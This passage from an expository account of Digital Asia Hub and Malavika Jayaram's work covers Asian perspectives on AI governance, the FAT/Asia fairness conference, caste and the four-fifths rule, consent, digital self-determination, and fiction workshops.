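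Kee said more bluntly that in Malaysia, enthusiasm for economic development was "basically a shorthand for let's not talk about human rights". Jayaram included this among the key issues in her report for the Internet Governance Forum, along with the point that countries adopt technology hastily because they hope to leapfrog stages of development. She evidently did not think her account of Asian optimism answered Kee's criticism.

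Later strategies give Park some support. India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan all published AI strategies between 2018 and 2025, some still in draft. All five prioritize uses that serve socio-economic development, according to CeRAI's *AI Governance In South Asia*. But socio-economic development covers clinics as well as exports, and the strategies also promise inclusion. Budgets would be a better test of Park's worry than strategy documents.

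### Anecdotes and excuses

The examples of a funeral, a tactless remark and a few start-ups do not show how billions of people think about AI. They are especially weak evidence of a contrast between Asia and the West, because that requires comparable evidence from both. But the contrast is still popular. In *Fear is a privilege*, an interview by Abdelsattar (2025), the anthropologist Payal Arora compared the global South's optimism with Western pessimism.

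Anecdotes can still support the narrower claim that designers who ignore local conditions will miss serious dangers. Watson's account of the Hong Kong workshop has a better example than the robot dogs. Rahul Batra spoke there about processing Burmese by computer, and Watson linked the talk to the hate speech against Rohingya Muslims that was spreading on Facebook in Myanmar. Nine months later the army began a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

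Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from eight AI deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, and from interviews with 17 developers and experts. They found that language, institutions, safety, the task, users' demographics and the field of work shaped how teams built the systems. This supports Jayaram's view that context matters, though these factors are more mundane than gods and spirits. They interviewed people who build or study such systems, so the study provides less evidence about how users feel.

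Jayaram wanted Asians to tell their own stories about AI, but a Western audience may remember only the strange ones, such as the Aibo funerals. Schneider and Yu (2026), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, observe that American and European fantasies about technology often cast people from the region as the exotic "Other". A priest praying over robot dogs fits that fantasy well.

The more serious charge is that talk of Asian perspectives gives governments an excuse to limit rights. In the 1990s, Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad invoked "Asian values" to defend limits on individual rights. Pak-Hang Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* describes two ways to do the same with AI. A government can say that the local culture has no strong notion of privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as respect for state intervention. Governments could support either argument with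 remarks made in Geneva, such as Marda's about Indians who wanted the state to count them.

Jayaram replied that Asia is not monolithic, which had also been the economist Amartya Sen's answer to the "Asian values" argument. If Asians disagree about privacy, no government can claim to speak for Asia on it. But a minister can appeal to Malaysian or Indian values instead, so the reply has to apply within countries too. UNDP's *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* gives good reason to think it does. Its listening exercise across several countries found that awareness of AI differed between urban and rural areas, that younger people often seemed more optimistic, and that women were less positive than men.

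But if opinion varies so much within countries, there is no single Asian perspective to represent, and the case for the series becomes the more modest claim that people from many places should help decide how AI works. Jayaram's record suggests that she would accept this. She had spent years criticising her own government over privacy, and nothing she said in Geneva excused a rights violation on cultural grounds.

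### What came out of the series

The Hub promised a white paper once the workshops were over. In Geneva, nine months after the last workshop, Jayaram said a report was still to come, along with three more publications: a collection of Asian AI case studies, a companion volume of essays on non-Western futures, and an AI "cookbook" with recipes for good policy. The cookbook was meant to help officials decide whether a problem needed AI at all.

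Digital Asia Hub's *Publications* (2018), the page meant to hold all its reports and essays, lists four titles in its menu. None is a report on the workshop series or a cookbook. The closest to the essays is Digital Asia Hub's *Drones & Dreams* (2019), a collection of short fiction. The closest to the case studies is Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's later *The Next Digital Decade*, two volumes written with the Hub that cover AI ethics among many other subjects.

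The series led to more meetings. Digital Asia Hub's *Asia Pacific-US AI Workshop* (2018) brought together 35 experts to discuss how to measure AI's social effects and rebuild trust. That workshop has a published write-up, but without the main report, nobody can check how many participants held the views Jayaram described or who disagreed. Others are now taking up the work. IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory Policy and Innovation Network* describes a Canadian-funded project that plans case studies and practical tools for Asian governments, much as the Hub did in 2017.

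### Who takes part in AI governance now

Jayaram claimed in 2017 that Western narratives dominated the discussion of AI. Asian governments were already taking part in it, though. She herself praised Japan for taking its draft principles on AI research to an international forum before making national policy.

They have since become much more prominent. South Korea hosted one of the international AI summits in 2024, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. An Indian official, Saurabh Garg, chaired its working group on democratising AI resources, according to Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network*. Digital Watch's *Regional Leaders Discuss AI-Ready Digital Infrastructure* describes another panel, which included an official from Uzbekistan and a co-chair of Indonesia's AI roadmap. These people come from the kinds of countries that were missing from the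 Seoul and Tokyo agendas.

A summit held in Asia can still include sessions where most speakers represent organisations from elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) advertised a session in New Delhi that would draw on practices from the "Global Majority". Two of its six speakers came from Indian organisations, the trade body Nasscom and the technology company Wipro. The others represented Google, xAI, a French research institute and the Future of Privacy Forum itself. The Forum, an American group, organised this session, which was one of many, so the choice of speakers is weak evidence about the summit as a whole.

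Critics in India had a broader complaint. The introduction to BehanBox's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026), an interview with Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of the research group IT for Change, says that everyone at the summit talked about equitable AI but that evidence, specifics and "communities themselves" were missing. By this account, holding the summit in Asia did more to change which governments and companies attended than to include the people who had been left out.

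Rule-making shows a similar mixture. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published its own guide to AI governance and ethics, and ASEAN's *Publications and Related Links* includes a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. But the OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia* explains that officials from the region met the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in Tokyo and Bangkok to put the OECD's own AI principles into practice. Japan and South Korea helped to adopt those principles as OECD members, but most South-East Asian countries do not belong to the OECD.

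Western influence is easier to see in the technology itself. South-East Asians speak more than 1,200 languages, while many large language models learn mainly from English and from Western views of the world. Noor and Kanitroj (2025) say in *Western Bias in AI* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle the region's cultures and histories poorly, and that local developers have begun to build their own models. This is a more concrete and testable form of Jayaram's complaint about imported stories, since researchers can measure how well a model answers in a language such as Burmese.

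In a session at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2017), Jayaram said that inclusion should give people agency and a say in how AI systems represent them. Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change argued at the same forum that participation was not enough, and was surprised that anyone could discuss inclusion without mentioning regulation. He said that people had "participated" in Facebook and Google for ten years and the companies still controlled them completely.

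## Fairness, consent and data rights: the FAT/Asia conference and later projects

From 2014, researchers in computing, law and the social sciences worked on how to tell whether AI systems treat people fairly, under the name fairness, accountability and transparency, or FAT. They met first at machine learning workshops and from 2018 at a yearly conference, now called FAccT, where American and European work dominated. Jayaram convened an Asian counterpart, FAT/Asia, at the University of Hong Kong on 11 and 12 January 2019.

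### Bringing the field to Hong Kong

In its call for papers, Digital Asia Hub planned an exchange of ideas between Asia and the wider field. A "Greatest Hits" track would bring the field's best-known papers to Asia. In another session, participants would start a paper on Asia's own unsolved problems, modelled on one about machine learning in East Africa. The Hub particularly wanted research on welfare, policing and marginalised communities. According to her Berkman Klein Center biography, Jayaram aims to bring non-Western perspectives "into dialogue" with the dominant ones.

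The money came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Hub did not name Google, which had supported the earlier workshops, among the funders.

The final agenda, Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/Asia*, lists eleven papers. Six came from institutions in Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and India, a better spread than in Seoul or Tokyo, though none came from South-East Asia. Judging by their titles, most of the papers were about law, policy or society, although the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung advertised "computationally rigorous methods". One paper mapped electricity grids in Nigeria and Zambia as well as Pakistan, so the conference did not quite have the "exclusive focus" on the region that Digital Asia Hub claimed.

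Both keynote speakers worked in the West. Rumman Chowdhury led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, and Payal Arora taught at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Arora's talk was titled "Regulated Data - Regulated Activism? Digital Activism in the GDPR Era". The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had taken effect eight months earlier. Such a law can protect activists by stopping companies from compiling files on people's politics, but the same rules may also restrict campaign groups that document abuses. The agenda gives only the talk's title, so it is unclear which effect Arora stressed.

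*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by an American team (Selbst, boyd, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), probably makes the best case for holding such a conference in Asia. It criticised the habit of treating software as a self-contained system that turns data into scores, which researchers then compare across groups. Even if a court's risk score passed every such test, judges might follow it for some defendants and override it for others, which testing the score alone would miss.

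Selbst and colleagues also described a "portability trap". Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a tool that is fair in one place can do harm in another with different laws, history and people. They warned that a new tool changes how people around it behave, that no formula captures everything people mean by fairness, and that the best solution to a problem is sometimes not technical.

Sneha Jha, of the speech technology company Nuance, presented a paper on the "performance gap" in languages with few digital resources. A language model learns from text and from examples that people have labelled. A language with millions of speakers can still have little of either, so each word appears less often in the training data and the model makes more mistakes.

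An average can hide this gap. Suppose that software for reading doctors' notes misses 5% of the drug allergies in English notes and 20% of those in Assamese notes. If 95% of the allergies are in English notes, the overall miss rate is 5.75%, which looks acceptable even though the software is four times as likely to miss an allergy in an Assamese note as in an English one.

### A fairness test that travels badly

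Noopur Raval, then at the University of California, Irvine, gave a paper on caste as a category in data for AI systems. A hypothetical hiring tool shows why the category matters. An American company sells software that ranks job applications, and checks it with the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, American regulators see a warning sign of discrimination if the selection rate for any racial group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest. The software selects 30% of white applicants and 27% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, so it passes.

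The company then sells the software to an employer in Pune. Under the American categories, nearly every applicant there is "Asian", so there is no second group to compare and the software cannot fail the test. But suppose that 600 of the applicants are from upper castes and 400 are Dalits, whom other castes once treated as untouchable. The software selects 240 of the upper-caste applicants (40%) and 80 of the Dalits (20%). The ratio of those rates is 0.5, so the software would have failed the test if anyone had recorded caste.

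Adding a caste column is difficult because applicants may not want to tell an employer their caste, and surnames are an unreliable guide. India's official list of Scheduled Castes has more than a thousand entries and has traditionally covered only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A test based on it could count a Dalit Christian as belonging to no disadvantaged caste.

Even with perfect caste data, the employer would have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose 300 of the upper-caste applicants and 100 of the Dalits have the required degree, because Dalits had worse access to universities. The software has then selected 80% of the qualified people in each group. This is fair if fairness means selecting qualified people at equal rates, but it still fails the four-fifths rule. Which standard to use depends on whether the employer should take unequal schooling as given or try to make up for it.

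Jayaram raised this problem at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum. She reported that a Princeton professor had counted 21 definitions of fairness. The professor said that lawyers are comfortable with having several, but complained that a computer scientist can't program all of them. The professor's name is missing from the captions, but this was almost certainly Arvind Narayanan, who gave a tutorial on 21 definitions two months later. Jayaram also mentioned a reply from people in the humanities, that there are many internets too, and she thought the problem was not so intractable.

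She was right that law copes with competing definitions, but partly because a judge can hear both sides and give reasons in each case. Software has to apply a rule that somebody, possibly a legislature, chose beforehand. India already reserves a share of public jobs for disadvantaged castes, while American law mostly forbids hiring quotas, so the two countries might reasonably want different tests for the same software. On the Geneva panel, Google's Jake Lucchi asked whether machine learning should be neutral or actively counter existing bias, and called it "very challenging" to say who should decide.

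Vidushi Marda, the Article 19 lawyer on the same panel, was more sceptical of the whole field. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, she said that nobody knew how to express "fair" in legal terms or in a way that made sense to a developer. She also thought transparency came too late, since people ask for it only after something has gone wrong. She preferred systems that people can examine from the start, with stricter standards for a court than for a trivial use. She also suggested norms against using features such as protected characteristics.

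That last suggestion would not help much in Pune, because software that is not given an applicant's caste can still learn from surnames, home districts and whether the applicant went to an English-medium school. An audience member objected that systems meant to find violent extremists may look for exactly the traits that such norms would put off limits.

Later research supports the worry about portability. Sambasivan, Arnesen, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, drew on 36 interviews and a study of systems in use. They found that Indian data is often unreliable for social reasons. Families share phones, for instance, so one account can describe several people. But they also warned that adapting a model's fairness tests to India could be "window dressing" if the people the model harms have no power over those who run it.

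A fairness test made for one country can be used in another if people who know the place rebuild a good part of it. For *KoBBQ* (2024), Jin, Kim, Lee and colleagues in South Korea adapted an American set of questions that test language models for social stereotypes. Some questions needed only translation. The researchers changed the social group in others and dropped those that made no sense in Korea. They then wrote new ones on matters such as family structure and a person's home region.

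Caste bias has also persisted through several generations of AI. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) tested several leading language models and found that they systematically reinforced caste stereotypes. But it measured what the models wrote, which is only indirect evidence about hiring or lending decisions.

### When nobody can refuse

Fairness tests concern what a system does with data about people. People are supposed to consent earlier, when the data is collected. For example, a website lists what it will record, and the visitor agrees or leaves. Jayaram told the forum in Geneva that "consent doesn't work", especially when sensors gather data in the background and people have no chance to opt out.

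A shopping centre might use cameras to estimate the age and mood of everyone who walks past. A sign at the door would inform people, but they could refuse only by shopping elsewhere. At a railway station or a welfare office, they might not even have that choice. Smart speakers raise a similar problem because guests have not agreed to the terms the owner accepted.

Jayaram gave a stranger example in Geneva while discussing the Hub's 2016 art show. She said that in a Hong Kong campaign called the Face of Litter, people took DNA from discarded cups and other rubbish and used AI to reconstruct the faces of those who had dropped it. Nobody can avoid shedding DNA throughout the day.

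Her argument is a stronger objection to relying on consent than to data protection law, which has other tools. European law lets organisations use data on several grounds besides consent, but whatever the ground, they may collect only what they need. A legislature can also ban a practice, as San Francisco did in May 2019 when it barred city agencies from using facial recognition. These limits protect a passer-by who never saw a notice, but they require a regulator or court willing to enforce them, which many of the countries Jayaram worried about lacked.

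Jac sm Kee, the Malaysian activist on the panel, suggested giving data sets an expiry date as another safeguard. Jayaram called them "self-destructing data sets". Expiry would limit what a future government or buyer could do with old records, but it wouldn't restrict how the data was first used.

A few months earlier, Jayaram had spoken at a roundtable on AI and trust that the Hub hosted alongside the world's main conference of privacy commissioners. Digital Asia Hub dates the event to 27 September 2018, but the year was almost certainly 2017. The 39th conference met in Hong Kong in September 2017 and the 40th in Brussels the next year, and Jayaram, speaking in Geneva in December 2017, mentioned what seems to be the same event. The ten speakers included academics, campaigners from Chile and Britain, and a Google employee from Japan.

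The Hub described trust as essential to relations between citizens and governments and between users and companies. This applies where sensors are widespread, because people who can't opt out have to rely on whoever runs the system. But more trust is good only if the operator deserves it. A shopping centre could win trust with a friendly sign and then sell the footage. The Hub's summary gives barriers to trust and solutions as topics but doesn't specify any, so it is hard to tell whether the speakers discussed misplaced trust.

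### Digital self-determination

Digital self-determination aims to give people more control over their data than clicking "agree" does. It develops from the right to "informational self-determination", which Germany's Constitutional Court recognised in 1983 in a case about the national census. Under that right, people can in principle decide who discloses and uses their data. Digital self-determination is broader and covers communities as well as individuals.

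From March to May 2021, the Hub and the Berkman Klein Center ran an online "research sprint" on digital self-determination for 25 graduate students from 21 countries. The sprint was part of The Ethics of Digitalisation, their joint project with the Humboldt Institute. The foundation Stiftung Mercator supported the project, and Germany's president was its patron. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Research sprint examines “digital self-determination” in increasingly interconnected world* (2021), the results would also serve a network on the subject led by Switzerland's foreign ministry.

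Digital Asia Hub asked the students to look at "collective embeddedness" rather than accounts of a good life that start from the individual. It also asked them to look at arrangements such as data cooperatives, which might help workers such as delivery riders. Each rider has to accept the app's terms or lose the work, so individual consent gives them very little. If a thousand riders pool their trip and pay records, they can see whether the app has cut pay in one district. They can also elect a board to decide which researchers or companies may use the data.

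The cooperative would still need the app company to hand over the records, which usually requires a law. Riders who dislike a decision can be outvoted, and the records also describe customers, who are not members.

It is unclear whose self-determination the idea covers. A rider, a cooperative and a state can all claim it, and their claims conflict. The Hub linked the term to "digital sovereignty", a phrase governments also use when they want more control over data within their borders. A government could therefore invoke self-determination to justify making a company store citizens' data where the police can reach it, which might leave citizens with less control.

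The term "digital self-determination" was also still being defined. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Building global open-access knowledge on Digital Self-Determination* (2021), one student, Constanza Vidal Bustamante, described defining it as a chance to map the main elements of debates across digital ethics. A regulator can't work out what to forbid from a concept that broad. The students also wrote the first Wikipedia entry on the term while they were still working out what it meant, although an encyclopaedia is supposed to record settled usage.

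Several partners later formed a network to test the idea in particular fields. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *International Digital Self-Determination Network*, each member is developing a case in a sector such as finance, migration or tourism, and Berkman Klein is working on schools. Developing these cases should require the members to specify who decides what. Jayaram's view of the concept is hard to establish. She directed one of the host organisations, but she had only five minutes on the programme for the first working session, to sum up at the end.

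### Fiction as a method

In December 2018, the Hub tried a less academic way of thinking about technology, holding a two-day workshop in Singapore where people wrote short fiction about AI and related technologies. Jayaram invited Amy Johnson, a fellow member of the Berkman Klein community, to design the workshop and edit the resulting book. Jayaram wrote the foreword, and the book came out at FAT/Asia in January 2019.

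Johnson explained the method in the introduction to Digital Asia Hub's *Drones and Dreams* (2019). The workshop was open to anyone who wanted to speculate, including people who were neither writers nor technologists. Participants worked from prompts, and the short deadline pushed them to commit to an idea before they could doubt it. At the end they wrote new prompts for readers to use. Their inventions include an app that devours dreams, encryption by scent, and "pre-citizens" in limbo while they try to become citizens of somewhere.

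One piece follows Bennie, who catches stray nanobots for a living. In the extract published by the Digital Asia Hub's partners at the Institute of Network Cultures, Bennie's team is understaffed, takes about 500 calls a day and dreads typhoon season. Many recruits quit after a week. An official listing the risks of nanobots would probably think of privacy and safety before the overworked people who have to catch them. Fiction is good at filling such gaps, though it doesn't show how likely any of these futures is.

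Johnson wanted to get away from the utopias and dystopias, particularly Western ones, that dominate talk about AI. Schneider and Yu have since made a similar case, urging scholars to treat Asia as a source of alternative futures. The workshop is weak evidence of what Asians in general imagine, because its participants chose to spend a weekend in Singapore writing speculative fiction. The launch had a similar limit because the Hub held it at a members-only club for entrepreneurs, although it had promised a public evening to make the subject more accessible.

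### From algorithms to platforms

Platform Futures, which ran from 2020 to 2023, shifted Digital Asia Hub's attention from single systems to the companies that run them. A fairness test can show that a shopping app ranks two groups of sellers differently, but not whether those sellers could switch to another app. If they couldn't, their consent to the app's terms means little. According to the Hub, the project covered privacy, competition, disinformation, hate speech and the movement of data across borders.

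Its main written output was a series called "Small Books for Big Platforms", edited by Nishant Shah. Digital Asia Hub's *Platform Futures* (2021) describes the series as a comparative study of data and platforms across the Asia-Pacific region. The Hub also published interviews and short videos with experts. Helani Galpaya, who heads the research organisation LIRNEasia, discussed what stops people in poorer countries from exercising choice, and King-wa Fu of the University of Hong Kong discussed how protesters used platforms in 2019. Jayaram often asked the questions, as she did in a June 2021 panel on data listed in Digital Asia Hub's *Mobile Ecosystems*.

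The last phase dealt more with trade and regulation. In March 2023 Dev Lewis led a discussion on digital trade with Deborah Elms of the Asia Trade Centre and Warwick Powell of Smart Trade Networks, recorded in Digital Asia Hub's *Innovations in Digital Trade and Infrastructure* (2023). One topic was data localisation laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. These laws can help local regulators enforce their rules, but they also raise costs for small firms and can make surveillance easier. The following month the Hub turned its roundtables into a three-week course for scholars and practitioners.

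### Jayaram's statements since 2023

Jayaram appears to have said little in public since then, and it is hard to find anything substantial from her on generative AI. In March 2024 she gave a talk called "Between the Lines" at Singapore Management University. According to the one-sentence synopsis in the university's *Ethics and Social/Corporate Responsibility Speaker Series* (2024), the talk would present exhibits and artefacts that show how different people "visualise ethical harms" and bring them to wider notice. This continues her interest in art and storytelling, but the synopsis does not mention chatbots or image generators.

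The Hub's partners have been more explicit. In 2023, the Digital Narratives Studio at the Chinese University of Hong Kong worked with the Hub and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung on false and misleading information during elections, according to the studio's *Reimagining Technologies*. In 2024, the studio published essays on authorship and anxiety in the age of generative AI, but these are its own writers' views. Jayaram's point about consent would extend easily to chatbots trained on web text, since most of the people who wrote that text had no chance to refuse, but she does not seem to have made that argument.
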